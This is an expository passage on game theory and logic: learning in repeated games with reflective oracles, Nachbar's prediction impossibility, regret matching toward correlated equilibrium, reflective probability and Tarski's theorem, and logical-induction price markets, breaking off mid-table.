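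Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, cite a theorem by Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang that some strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma need only a modest amount of computation in each round (they run in polynomial time) but have no computable response that is even approximately optimal. Dargaj and Simonsen also determined which two-player games have computable strategies without computable best responses, for deterministic strategies and long-run averages. These are the games in which, for at least one player, the highest payoff available in a round depends on what the opponent does. Rock-paper-scissors isn't one of them, because every move can be beaten, so a player can respond optimally by simulating the opponent and playing the winning reply.

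Discounting makes approximate best responses computable. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 44 rounds has less than 1% of the total weight, so a program can simulate a known opponent that far ahead and choose the best plan. Only an exact best response can be uncomputable. Players who accept approximate best responses might therefore seem able to use only computable strategies.

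### Prediction against optimization

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found an obstacle that does not depend on computability. Suppose the first player in repeated matching pennies, who wins if the coins match, follows a deterministic strategy s that is optimal given this player's beliefs. Let s′ be the strategy for the second player that always shows the opposite of what s shows. If the first player could learn to predict s′, then s would at some point call for a move that the player expects to lose, so s would not be optimal. The first player therefore cannot learn to predict s′ while following s. But s′ is only a trivial modification of s, so any class that contains s and allows such modifications also contains s′. Players who have best responses in such a class therefore cannot learn to predict every strategy in it.

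Nachbar's example has three strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss every round. Each player gives all three positive probability. The best first move depends on the player's prior. From the second round on, it is optimal to act as if the opponent will always repeat their first move. Suppose the first player starts with heads and the second with tails. The first player switches to tails to match the second, and the second stays with tails to avoid matching heads. From then on both show tails, and the second player loses every round. But the second player has seen heads followed by tails, which only the coin toss allows, and so continues to believe that the opponent is tossing a fair coin and that no reply is better than any other.

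Adding more complicated strategies to the class doesn't help, because the best responses become more complicated too. If the class contains all strategies, it contains the best responses, but prediction becomes impossible. For any prediction method, some opponent always makes the move to which the method assigns the lower probability, so the method's forecasts are wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

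Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict either. If a randomized strategy is optimal, so is every deterministic strategy that chooses only actions the randomized one might take. Nachbar assumes that the class contains at least one such deterministic strategy for each randomized one. Under this and similar assumptions, the theorem covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and several other games for any discount factor. If players are impatient enough, it covers every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than any alternative. Nachbar also shows that the conflict remains for deterministic strategies when players only approximately optimize, if they must stay close to optimal throughout the game and not just at the start. For impatient players, the same is true of programs that can toss coins.

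In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a different impossibility theorem. They add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in a game like matching pennies. A player who maximizes expected payoff randomizes only if both actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. With random payoffs this has probability zero, so both players act deterministically. If they could also predict each other, one of them would be knowingly choosing to lose. So with probability one they fail to learn to predict each other, and their play does not converge to an equilibrium.

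### A large class with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues, and later Wyeth and colleagues, solved the grain-of-truth problem by using the class of strategies computable by programs with access to a fixed reflective oracle. Proving that such an oracle exists requires nothing stronger than weak König's lemma. The class contains every computable strategy. All its strategies can be listed, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that might never stop, so every program defines a strategy. No program can list all the computable strategies without also listing programs that never stop.

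Each player's beliefs give every program on the list a positive weight. The player's forecast averages the programs' forecasts, weighted by how well each program fits the history so far. Since the oracle lets a program compute these probabilities to any precision, the averaged forecast is itself a strategy in the class.

If the weights add up to less than 1, as they do in Solomonoff induction, Bayes' rule requires dividing by a quantity that a program can only approximate from below. Wyeth and colleagues instead write a program that refers to its own source code and queries the oracle for its own earlier forecasts. The oracle fills in any missing probability, and the program divides by the completed forecasts. The resulting forecast still gives every strategy in the class at least a fixed positive share of its true probability, which is all that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires.

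The best response to these beliefs is also in the class. After any history, a program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action by looking far enough ahead, since discounting limits how much later rounds matter. As in a one-shot game, it then queries the oracle about which action is better and plays the action the oracle returns. It needs the oracle for this step because estimates of finite precision cannot establish that two values are equal, so it cannot always pick the larger value by comparing estimates.

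The other players therefore give positive weight to each player's best response, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In any repeated game with computable payoffs, for every ε > 0, the players almost surely reach a point after which they play nearly as in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who heavily discount the future end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. They randomize because the oracle's answers are random when heads and tails have the same value, not because their goals require it.

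The oracle also provides the missing best response in the prisoner's dilemma. It lets the player produce a sequence that separates A from B, one bit per test round, so the opponent never finds a mistake.

This solution gives up Nachbar's assumption about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the action of the t-th program on the list and then does the opposite. If the t-th program is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so the strategy never takes that program's action in round t. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes, in some round, an action that this randomized strategy would never choose. The class still contains all simple modifications of its members, and its players still learn to predict each other.

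Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply, because a payoff with a random real number added is almost surely not computable. With computable payoffs, the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that two actions have exactly equal values. One could build a new oracle for programs that can read the randomly changed payoffs, but each player's beliefs would then depend on the opponent's payoffs, which the player isn't supposed to know.

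Leike and colleagues stated in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to agents with a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the earlier paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies required for the proof. They supply both and extend the construction to games with more than two actions. They also correct the earlier claim that players must know the others are Bayesian, since it is enough for the others' strategies to belong to the class.

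### When the game is unknown

If players don't know the rules or payoffs of the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough for them to learn to play an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first agent wins two thirds of the rounds. Each could do better, the first by always showing heads and the second by always showing tails.

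However, each agent's prior gives a very high probability to worlds in which any departure from its current pattern leads to a reward of 0 forever. The prior also gives the true game a positive probability, but the agent never gets evidence favoring the true game over those worlds, because they all predict the same observations until it departs from the pattern. Since its current reward is positive, it never takes the risk. Both agents maximize expected reward, yet they never come close to an equilibrium.

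*Thompson sampling* is an old method that makes agents explore. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one, instead of averaging over all possible environments. It follows each draw until only a small fraction of the discounted future remains, then updates its beliefs and draws again. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, each draw lasts 44 rounds. In the matching-pennies example, the second agent will eventually draw an environment in which showing tails is safe. If such environments have a total probability of 1/1000 at each draw, this takes a thousand draws on average. The agent then shows tails for 44 rounds and finds that nothing terrible happens.

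If the weights add up to 1, a program with the oracle can run Thompson sampling, so the agents' strategies again belong to the class. Leike and colleagues proved that when all agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that a given agent is playing an ε-best response converges to 1. The result holds in any computable game, including a single endless game that isn't made of repeated rounds, even if the agents don't know that other agents exist.

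The equilibrium is weaker than the one the oracle gives to players who know each other's strategies. Those players respond optimally after every history, including ones that never occur, whereas learning agents may remain wrong about situations they haven't met. The theorem also compares each agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent may be playing a best response even after its exploration has permanently worsened that position.

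### What convergence in the limit leaves out

One can choose the oracle so that all these strategies are limit computable. Leike and colleagues compare this to an *anytime algorithm*, which one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. But one can't tell how good that answer is, and an agent that has to move now can only use its current guess. The convergence theorems apply only to agents that follow the limiting strategies exactly, not to agents that act on preliminary guesses.

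Even with the exact oracle, no program can compute how long learning will take. Consider an opponent who shows heads until program i stops and then shows tails forever. Until the switch, this opponent looks the same as one who always shows heads, so if program i takes very long to stop, the player will be almost certain of heads in the round when tails first appears. Suppose a program could compute, for each i, a round after which the player's forecasts are good. Apart from finitely many early rounds, which can be checked directly, we could then decide whether program i ever stops by running it up to that round. The limit on the total error still holds, but it restricts only the number of bad forecasts, not when they happen.

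The agents must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how this could be justified for people in general, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The theorems don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. That depends on the oracle, the agents' priors and chance events during play. In the prisoner's dilemma with grim trigger strategies, permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both possible.

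### Correlated equilibrium without a fixed-point theorem

Much weaker tools are enough if players don't have to predict each other. An early example is fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the opponent draws every move from the same unknown distribution, and responds to the frequencies seen so far. In matching pennies these frequencies approach one half, although neither player randomizes. But Nachbar notes that in some larger games the frequencies never settle, and the players fall into cycles that are obvious to an observer but not to them.

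Better procedures are designed to reach a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws the players' actions independently.

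Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing, and each can stop or go. If both stop, each gets 6. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, each gets 0. The mediator chooses with equal probability between telling both to stop, telling only the first to go, and telling only the second to go. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will stop, and so gets 7 by going and 6 by stopping. For a driver who hears "stop", the other is equally likely to stop or go, so the driver gets 4 on average by stopping and 3.5 by going. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomize, each goes with probability 1/3 and gets about 4.67 on average.

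The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the action combinations, whereas those for a Nash equilibrium multiply the players' probabilities together. In 1989 Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler used this linearity to prove, without a fixed-point theorem, that correlated equilibria exist. Their proof uses a zero-sum game between the mediator and a critic. The critic names a player and two actions, a and b, and wins whatever that player would gain by playing b when told to play a. A correlated equilibrium is a strategy for the mediator that keeps the critic's expected winnings at or below zero.

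By the duality theorem of linear programming, the mediator has such a strategy if they could achieve the same result after learning the critic's probabilities. For a given player, let y(a, b) be the probability that the critic names that player and the pair (a, b). The mediator chooses the player's action from a distribution q for which, for every action b,

Σ_a q(a) y(a, b) = q(b) Σ_a y(b, a).

If probability flows from a to b at rate q(a) y(a, b), the equation means that the flow into each action equals the flow out of it. Such a q always exists and can be found by solving linear equations. The mediator draws each player's action independently from that player's q. Let u(a) be the player's expected payoff from action a. The critic's expected winnings from this player are the sum of q(a) y(a, b) (u(b) − u(a)) over all pairs. This sum is 0 because each u(a) is multiplied by the flow into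 a minus the flow out of a, which is 0.

With rational payoffs, the calculation uses only rational numbers, so a program can carry it out exactly. With real payoffs this fails, as it does for Nash equilibrium, because even a single player has to choose the larger of two real numbers, and no program can do that in every case.

### Regret matching

In 2000 Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that players can reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator. For every pair of actions, each player keeps a *regret* R(a, b), the total they would have gained by playing b in every past round in which they played a. The player then chooses the next action from a distribution q that satisfies the flow equation, with the positive regrets in place of the critic's probabilities. In a simpler version, the player switches from the last action to each alternative with a probability proportional to the regret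 for not having played it, and otherwise repeats the last action.

With two actions, the flow equation sets the probability of going next to the positive regret for having stopped, divided by the sum of both positive regrets. Suppose the two drivers meet every day and both start by going. Each gets 0 but would have got 2 by stopping, which gives a regret of 2 for having gone, so both stop the next day. Each then gets 6 but would have got 7 by going, which adds a regret of 1 for having stopped. Each therefore goes with probability 1/3 on the third day. The table follows one possible outcome of the random choices.

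| Round | Actions (first, second) | First driver's regret for going, for stopping | Second driver's regret for going, for stopping | Chance of going next (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go, go | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | stop, stop | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | go, stop | 1, 1 | 2, −1 | 1/2, 0 |
| 4 | go, stop | 0, 1 | 2, −3 | 1, 0 |

From then on the first driver always goes and the second always stops. Their largest regrets stay at 1 and 2, so after 100 rounds their average regrets per round are 0.01 and 0.02. In matching pennies, play never settles like this, but each of the four combinations of heads and tails comes up about a quarter of the time in the long run.

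The general rate follows from the same calculation as the existence proof. Suppose a player has m actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, and let S be the sum of the squares of the positive regrets. Each round changes at most m − 1 regrets, by at most 1 each. Squaring the new regrets therefore adds at most m − 1 to S, plus a term that multiplies each old positive regret by its change. The expected value of this term is 0 because of the flow equation. After T rounds, S is at most (m − 1)T on average, so the largest average regret per round is at most

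√((m − 1) / T)

in expectation. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.01. The bound holds whatever the other players do. If everyone uses the procedure, the frequencies of the combinations form an approximate correlated equilibrium, because a player's average regret for a pair of actions is exactly what they would gain by disobeying a mediator who used those frequencies. The players need no priors, no oracle and no knowledge of each other's payoffs.

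No method can guarantee average regret below the order of 1/√T against every possible opponent, but players can learn faster if they all use suitable methods. In 2025 Ashkan Soleymani, Georgios Piliouras and Gabriele Farina gave a procedure for n players whose average regret is of order n (log m)² (log T) / T. Regret here is relative to the best single action, so the procedure leads to *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which players must decide whether to obey the mediator before they hear what to do.

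In 2024, Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich, and independently Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, improved the bounds for full correlated equilibrium. Both groups bound *swap regret*, which compares a player with the best rule for replacing each action by another. To bring average swap regret below a fixed ε, earlier methods needed a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of actions, m, while the new methods need only a power of log m. This matters when an action is a complete plan for many moves, because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of moves. However, the exponent on log m grows roughly like 1/ε, and both groups proved that some exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable unless the number of rounds grows almost in proportion to m.

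### Why Nash equilibrium is harder to reach

Regret matching is *uncoupled*, meaning that no player's behavior depends on the others' payoffs. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if players smoothly adjust their mixed strategies based on their own payoffs and everyone's current mixed strategies, no uncoupled procedure leads to Nash equilibrium in every game.

Their proof uses three players with two actions each. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 play their first action. Player 1 is indifferent between their actions exactly when x₃ = a₃, player 2 when x₁ = a₁, and player 3 when x₂ = a₂. One can arrange the players' preferences so that (a₁, a₂, a₃) is the only Nash equilibrium.

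Player 1's payoffs involve a₃ but not a₁ or a₂. If x₃ = a₃, these payoffs are therefore consistent with the current strategies being the equilibrium, whatever x₁ and x₂ are. Players must stay put in equilibrium, so player 1 must stay put whenever x₃ = a₃. Near the equilibrium, x₁ therefore changes at a rate roughly proportional to x₃ − a₃. Similarly, x₂ changes in proportion to x₁ − a₁, and x₃ in proportion to x₂ − a₂. Let c be the product of the three constants of proportionality. Small deviations then behave like e^{λt}, where λ can be any of the three complex cube roots of c. If c is not 0, at least one of these roots has a positive real part, so some deviations from the equilibrium grow. The theorem excludes the borderline case c = 0.

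Players who remember earlier rounds and experiment at random can avoid this result. Foster and Young, and later Hart and Mas-Colell, proposed procedures in which players search randomly for an equilibrium by trying out strategies until nobody has a reason to change. Kalai and Lehrer's players also don't know each other's payoffs, but they can approach a Nash equilibrium because they remember the entire history and start with beliefs that contain a grain of truth.

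## Probabilities for statements about one's own probabilities

An agent's degree of belief in a statement can affect whether the statement is true. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) gives the example of Alice, whose boss will promote her exactly if her degree of belief that she will get the promotion is below 1/2. Suppose Alice knows this rule and her own degree of belief. Then no degree of belief seems right. If hers is below 1/2, she can infer that she will get the promotion, so it should be 1. If it is 1/2 or more, she can infer that she won't, so it should be 0.

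Logic also produces statements whose truth depends on the probability the agent assigns to them. Every sentence has a code number, so a formula of arithmetic can describe sentences. By the *diagonal lemma*, for every formula F(x) there is a sentence G such that basic arithmetic proves that G is equivalent to F('G'), where 'G' is the code number of G. So if the language has a symbol for the agent's probabilities, some sentence G is equivalent to "the probability of G is below 1/2".

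### Tarski's theorem

In 1933 Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent theory with basic arithmetic can define truth for its own language. Such a definition would be a formula True(x) for which the theory proves, for every sentence φ, that φ is equivalent to True('φ'). By the diagonal lemma, the theory also proves that some sentence G is equivalent to "not True('G')". But the definition makes G equivalent to True('G'), so the theory would be inconsistent. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) uses a closely related version of the theorem, that no formula of arithmetic is satisfied by exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic.

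One response to Tarski's theorem is a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate only for the languages below it. Another is to give some sentences a third value, "undefined". *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, instead assigns probabilities to sentences. The four developed the idea at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in the theorem.

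### Coherence and reflection

Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and add a symbol Pr to its language. Let P be the function that gives the agent's actual probabilities for all sentences, including those that contain Pr. P is *coherent* if it meets two conditions:

- If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

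A coherent P is equivalent to a probability distribution over the complete consistent theories that extend T, where P(φ) is the probability that a theory drawn from the distribution contains φ.

Coherence doesn't ensure that Pr describes P. For example, P(φ) could be 0.3 even though P gives probability 1 to the sentence "Pr('φ') = 0.9". Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reflection* condition for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

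if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1.

The agent thus knows each of its own probabilities to any finite precision.

Now let G be equivalent to "Pr('G') < 1/2", like Alice's promotion. If P(G) were below 1/2, reflection would make the agent certain that Pr('G') < 1/2, which is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that Pr('G') > 1/2, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be 1/2. The agent is then certain that Pr('G') lies in any given open interval around 1/2, such as (0.499, 0.501), but it gives probability 1/2 to Pr('G') being below 1/2. A reflective oracle handles a program that contradicts it in a similar way, by answering at random in the borderline case.

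The sentence G shows that the intervals have to be open. If they were closed, the first two cases would still rule out every value of P(G) except 1/2. But 1/2 lies in the closed interval from 1/2 to 1, so the agent would have to be certain that Pr('G') is at least 1/2, and P(G) would be 0, a contradiction. According to a discussion under the announcement *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the four authors tried closed intervals without success.

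### The fixed-point proof

The original proof that a coherent and reflective P exists is similar to the one for reflective oracles. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches it.

Let K be the set of all coherent assignments. K is nonempty, because any complete consistent extension of T gives a coherent assignment with values 0 and 1. It is convex, because the average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is compact, because it is a closed subset of a countable product of intervals [0, 1], one for each sentence.

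For each P in K, let f(P) be the set of assignments Q in K that describe P correctly, meaning that Q(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. An assignment P is reflective if it belongs to f(P).

Kakutani's theorem requires each f(P) to be nonempty and convex and the graph of f to be closed. Convexity follows as it does for K. For nonemptiness, given any finite set of the statements that Q must be certain of, we can make them all true by interpreting Pr as a function with suitable rational values at finitely many sentences and 0 elsewhere. By compactness, some complete theory contains all the required statements, and it gives an assignment in f(P).

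To show that the graph of f is closed, suppose P_n converges to P, Q_n is in f(P_n), and Q_n converges to Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < P_n(φ) < b for all large n, because the interval is open. So Q_n(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1 for all large n, and therefore Q(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1. This means Q is in f(P), and the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point.

As with reflective oracles, the proof doesn't need the axiom of choice. A reader of the draft showed this with an absoluteness argument.

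### A proof from weak König's lemma

The theorem needs much less than this proof uses. The argument below does not seem to be in print.

Coherence and reflection are both closed conditions, and if a program can list the axioms of T, a finite computation can detect any violation. If P violates coherence, some finite list of its values conflicts with a proof in T, and good enough approximations to those values reveal the conflict. If P violates reflection, then a < P(φ) < b and P(a < Pr('φ') < b) < 1 for some φ, a and b. Because these inequalities are strict, good enough approximations confirm them. The finite tables of approximate values that no check has yet ruled out form a computable tree whose paths are the coherent and reflective assignments.

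We still have to show, without using Kakutani's theorem, that the tree is infinite. Take sentences φ₁, …, φ_m and a whole number N. For every list y of m multiples of 1/N between 0 and 1, add to T the axioms Pr('φ_i') = y_i. The resulting theory is consistent, because we could turn any proof of a contradiction in it into a proof of a contradiction in T by replacing Pr with a function that has these m values and is 0 elsewhere. Let C_y be a complete consistent extension of this theory.

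Let x be any list of m numbers between 0 and 1. Let y be the list obtained by randomly rounding each x_i to one of the two neighboring multiples of 1/N, with probabilities chosen so that the average result is x_i. Let P_x(φ) be the probability that C_y contains φ. P_x is coherent, and its values vary continuously with x. By Brouwer's theorem, the map that sends x to (P_x(φ₁), …, P_x(φ_m)) has a fixed point. At a fixed point, P_x(φ_i) = x_i for each i, and P_x assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr('φ_i') is within 1/N of x_i.

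For Alice's sentence G and N = 10, the fixed point is x = 5/11, or about 0.455. Rounding gives 0.4 with probability 5/11 and 0.5 with probability 6/11. G is true when the rounded value is 0.4 and false when it is 0.5, so G has probability 5/11, which equals x as required. With N = 1,000, the fixed point is 500/1,001, which is close to 1/2.

So for each N, some coherent assignment satisfies reflection for the first N sentences with a tolerance of 1/N. These conditions are closed and become stricter as N grows, so by compactness some P satisfies them all, and this P is reflective. Brouwer's theorem, the existence of the completions C_y and the final compactness step all follow from weak König's lemma, so the proof works in WKL0. If a program can list the axioms of T, the low basis theorem gives a P whose values are computable from a low set.

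Mercier and colleagues had already constructed limit computable coherent assignments, without requiring reflection. They consider limit computability useless for finite beings, because we don't know at any stage how far the current guess is from the limit. A low assignment has the same drawback.

### Why no program can compute the probabilities

If T contains PA, then a coherent P, like a completion of PA, yields a separating sequence, which no program can compute. To get the sequence, we approximate the probability of each sentence "program n outputs 0 on input n" to within 1/4 and check whether the result is above 1/2. So no coherent P is computable, and every coherent P has PA degree.

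No program can compute P. Mercier and colleagues prove this by extracting a complete theory from P. They go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the probability that all the accepted sentences are true above 0. A program cannot even produce lower bounds that converge to the probabilities. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), lower bounds on P(not φ) would give upper bounds on P(φ), and the program could compute P.

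The argument with separating sequences doesn't use reflection, so coherence alone requires PA degree. Any set of PA degree can compute an assignment that is both coherent and reflective, so knowing one's own probabilities to any finite precision requires no more computing power than coherence does. The existence theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA0 if it covers all consistent theories that contain a weak fragment of arithmetic. To separate two disjoint sets, we add a new predicate to the fragment, with axioms that make it true of every number in the first set and false of every number in the second. The probabilities of the predicate then give a separating set.

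*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that coherence is demanding because the agent must be certain of the output of every computation that stops, however long it takes. The beliefs in *Logical Induction* (2016) are computable at every stage but become coherent only in the limit.

### What the agent gets wrong about itself

Let S be equivalent to "Pr('S') < 1". If P(S) were below 1, reflection would make the agent certain that Pr('S') < 1, and hence certain of S, contradicting the assumption. So P(S) = 1, and the agent is certain that its probability for S is less than 1 even though it is 1.

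The agent is also certain that Pr('S') is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. T proves that any number below 1 is also below 1 − 1/n for some n. The agent is therefore certain that Pr('S') < 1 − 1/n for some n, but it assigns probability 0 to this inequality for each particular n. Logicians call such beliefs *ω-inconsistent*. They are consistent, but true only in non-standard models of arithmetic, which contain infinitely large numbers. In such a model, Pr('S') can differ from 1 by an infinitesimal amount.

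The agent thus violates *Gaifman's condition*, which requires the probability of "there is an n such that ψ(n)" to be the limit of the probabilities of "ψ(0) or … or ψ(n)". Mercier and colleagues show that any coherent assignment that meets this condition gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof starts with simple statements that PA proves whenever they are true, then adds one quantifier at a time. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines such an assignment, so it cannot be limit computable. With reflection, no assignment, computable or not, meets the condition for all sentences that contain Pr.

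The agent gives probability 0 to the true statement that its probabilities are coherent and reflective, although it knows each individual probability to any finite precision. Suppose one of the complete theories in the lottery contained the statements that Pr is coherent and that it satisfies reflection for all sentences and intervals. Within that theory, we could repeat the argument that P(S) = 1 and conclude that Pr('S') = 1, so S would be false. But P(S) = 1, so theories in which S is false have total probability 0.

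These results limit the sense in which P defines truth. A limit computable P can be defined in arithmetic, so by Tarski's theorem it must assign some true sentences of arithmetic a probability below 1. If T instead contained every true sentence of arithmetic, P would assign them all probability 1, but no arithmetical formula could define P.

Reflection also has limited use in making decisions. A comment under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an agent that can take $5 or choose a bet that pays $10 unless G′ is true, where G′ is equivalent to "Pr('G′') < 0.1". Reflection implies P(G′) = 0.1, so the bet is worth $9 on average. But the agent may be certain that it will take the $5. Reflection then doesn't constrain its beliefs about what would happen if it chose the bet, so it may expect that G′ would be true. If it does, it takes the $5, as it was certain it would. Another comment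 suggests calculating the expected payoff of each action without conditioning on the agent's choosing it, and sketches how this would lead several agents to a Nash equilibrium.

### Introspection and the alternatives

The reflection condition describes the agent from outside, but *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2022) studies theories that contain the rules for Pr as axioms and let one infer Pr('φ') = 1 from any proof of φ. The basic theory requires probabilities to add up only for finitely many alternatives. It is true of the standard natural numbers under a suitable interpretation of Pr, and it proves no new mathematical theorems.

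Adding a version of Gaifman's condition as an axiom makes the theory ω-inconsistent and much stronger, so that it proves statements about numbers that PA doesn't. Cieśliński and colleagues consider ω-inconsistency almost as bad as inconsistency and reject this theory. An agent with a reflective P has the same defect, although its mistakes about the values of individual probabilities are infinitesimal.

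The basic theory becomes inconsistent if we add the introspection axiom that whenever Pr('φ') = 1, the agent is certain of this. It also becomes inconsistent if we add a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought uncontroversial, which says that given that my probability for φ is a, the probability of φ should be a. Let S be a sentence whose negation is equivalent to "Pr('S') = 1". Given that Pr('S') = 1, S is false, but the principle requires it to have probability 1. To avoid this conflict, the theory must prove that "Pr('S') = 1" has probability 0, and therefore that S has probability 1. Since the theory has now proved that Pr('S') = 1, this statement must have probability 1 as well, which contradicts its having probability 0.

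Campbell-Moore prefers to restate introspection with a truth predicate instead of allowing infinitesimal errors. If it is true that φ has probability at least r, the agent must be certain of this. This version is consistent if the accompanying theory of truth is. One such theory, adapted from Saul Kripke's work on the liar paradox, can be understood as giving sentences intervals of probabilities instead of single numbers. Its drawback is that "λ or not λ" need not have probability 1 if λ is the liar sentence. Campbell-Moore also gives a complete set of axioms and rules for this theory, but no program can write out a proof that uses the rule for inferring "φ(n) for all n", because that rule has infinitely many premises: φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), and so on.

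A third approach keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but revises them in stages. In one version, a sentence's probability at each stage is the fraction of earlier stages at which the sentence was true. Alice's sentence is true at the next stage if this fraction is below 1/2 and false otherwise, so the fraction approaches 1/2. The stages continue beyond all the finite ones, and Campbell-Moore finds it hard to justify calling any particular stage the correct one.

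## Logical induction

A coherent agent must be certain of everything that follows from its axioms. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. For an agent that hasn't computed the digit, a probability of 1/10 seems more sensible. The agent could remove this uncertainty by computing the digit, without any new observation.

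In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti argued that an agent must be coherent to avoid *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who has done a calculation that the agent hasn't can make a Dutch book against the agent. In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor therefore require only that no bookmaker with limited computing time can win an unlimited amount.

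### Prices and traders

The agent revises its probabilities every day. Its probability for a sentence φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is also the price at which it will buy or sell shares in φ. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A *trader* is a program that writes an order for each day n in time polynomial in n. The order covers finitely many sentences. For each one, it gives the number of shares to buy as a continuous function of all prices up to and including that day's, and a negative number means a sale. Traders build these functions from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maxima and the operation 1/max(1, x).

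We value a trader's holdings each day in that day's *plausible worlds*, which are all the ways of making sentences true or false that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make every theorem published so far true. A trader *exploits* the agent if the trader's net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

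If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could exploit the agent by buying one share a day. Once the theorem prover publishes the sentence, each share is worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit from sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5, but after the prover publishes "φ or ψ", they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

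*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the definition needs plausible worlds. If a market paid out only when someone found a proof, the price of φ would be an estimate of whether φ is provable, not whether it is true. With plausible worlds, even an unprovable sentence can have a positive probability, and traders push the prices of φ and "not φ" towards a sum of 1.

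### How the algorithm sets prices

The orders depend on the day's prices, and the algorithm has to choose those prices so that the orders make almost no money. This would be impossible if orders could change discontinuously with price. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise makes money at every price. A continuous order that buys χ at one price and sells it at another must do neither at some price in between.

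The first part of the algorithm, the *market maker*, sets prices for a single order. Suppose the order covers k sentences and buys T_i(p) shares of the i-th one when the prices are p = (p₁, …, p_k). We replace each p_i by

p_i + T_i(p),

rounded to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range, as in the finite argument for reflective oracles. Since orders are continuous, this map has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it cannot profit in any world.

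The fixed point may be irrational, but the market maker doesn't need to find it. Some rational prices near it keep the order's gain at or below 2^−n in every world. The market maker searches through all lists of rational prices until it finds one that meets this bound. Checking each list takes finitely many steps, because only the truth values of the k sentences matter and there are at most 2^k combinations.

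For example, suppose there is one sentence φ with price p, and one trader who buys 1 − 2p² shares every day. Demand falls from one share at a price of 0 to minus one share at a price of 1. Trading stops only at p = 1/√2, which is irrational. On day 3 the trader may gain at most 1/8. If the market maker tries fractions in order of their denominators, it makes these calculations:

| Price | Shares bought | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false |
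|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
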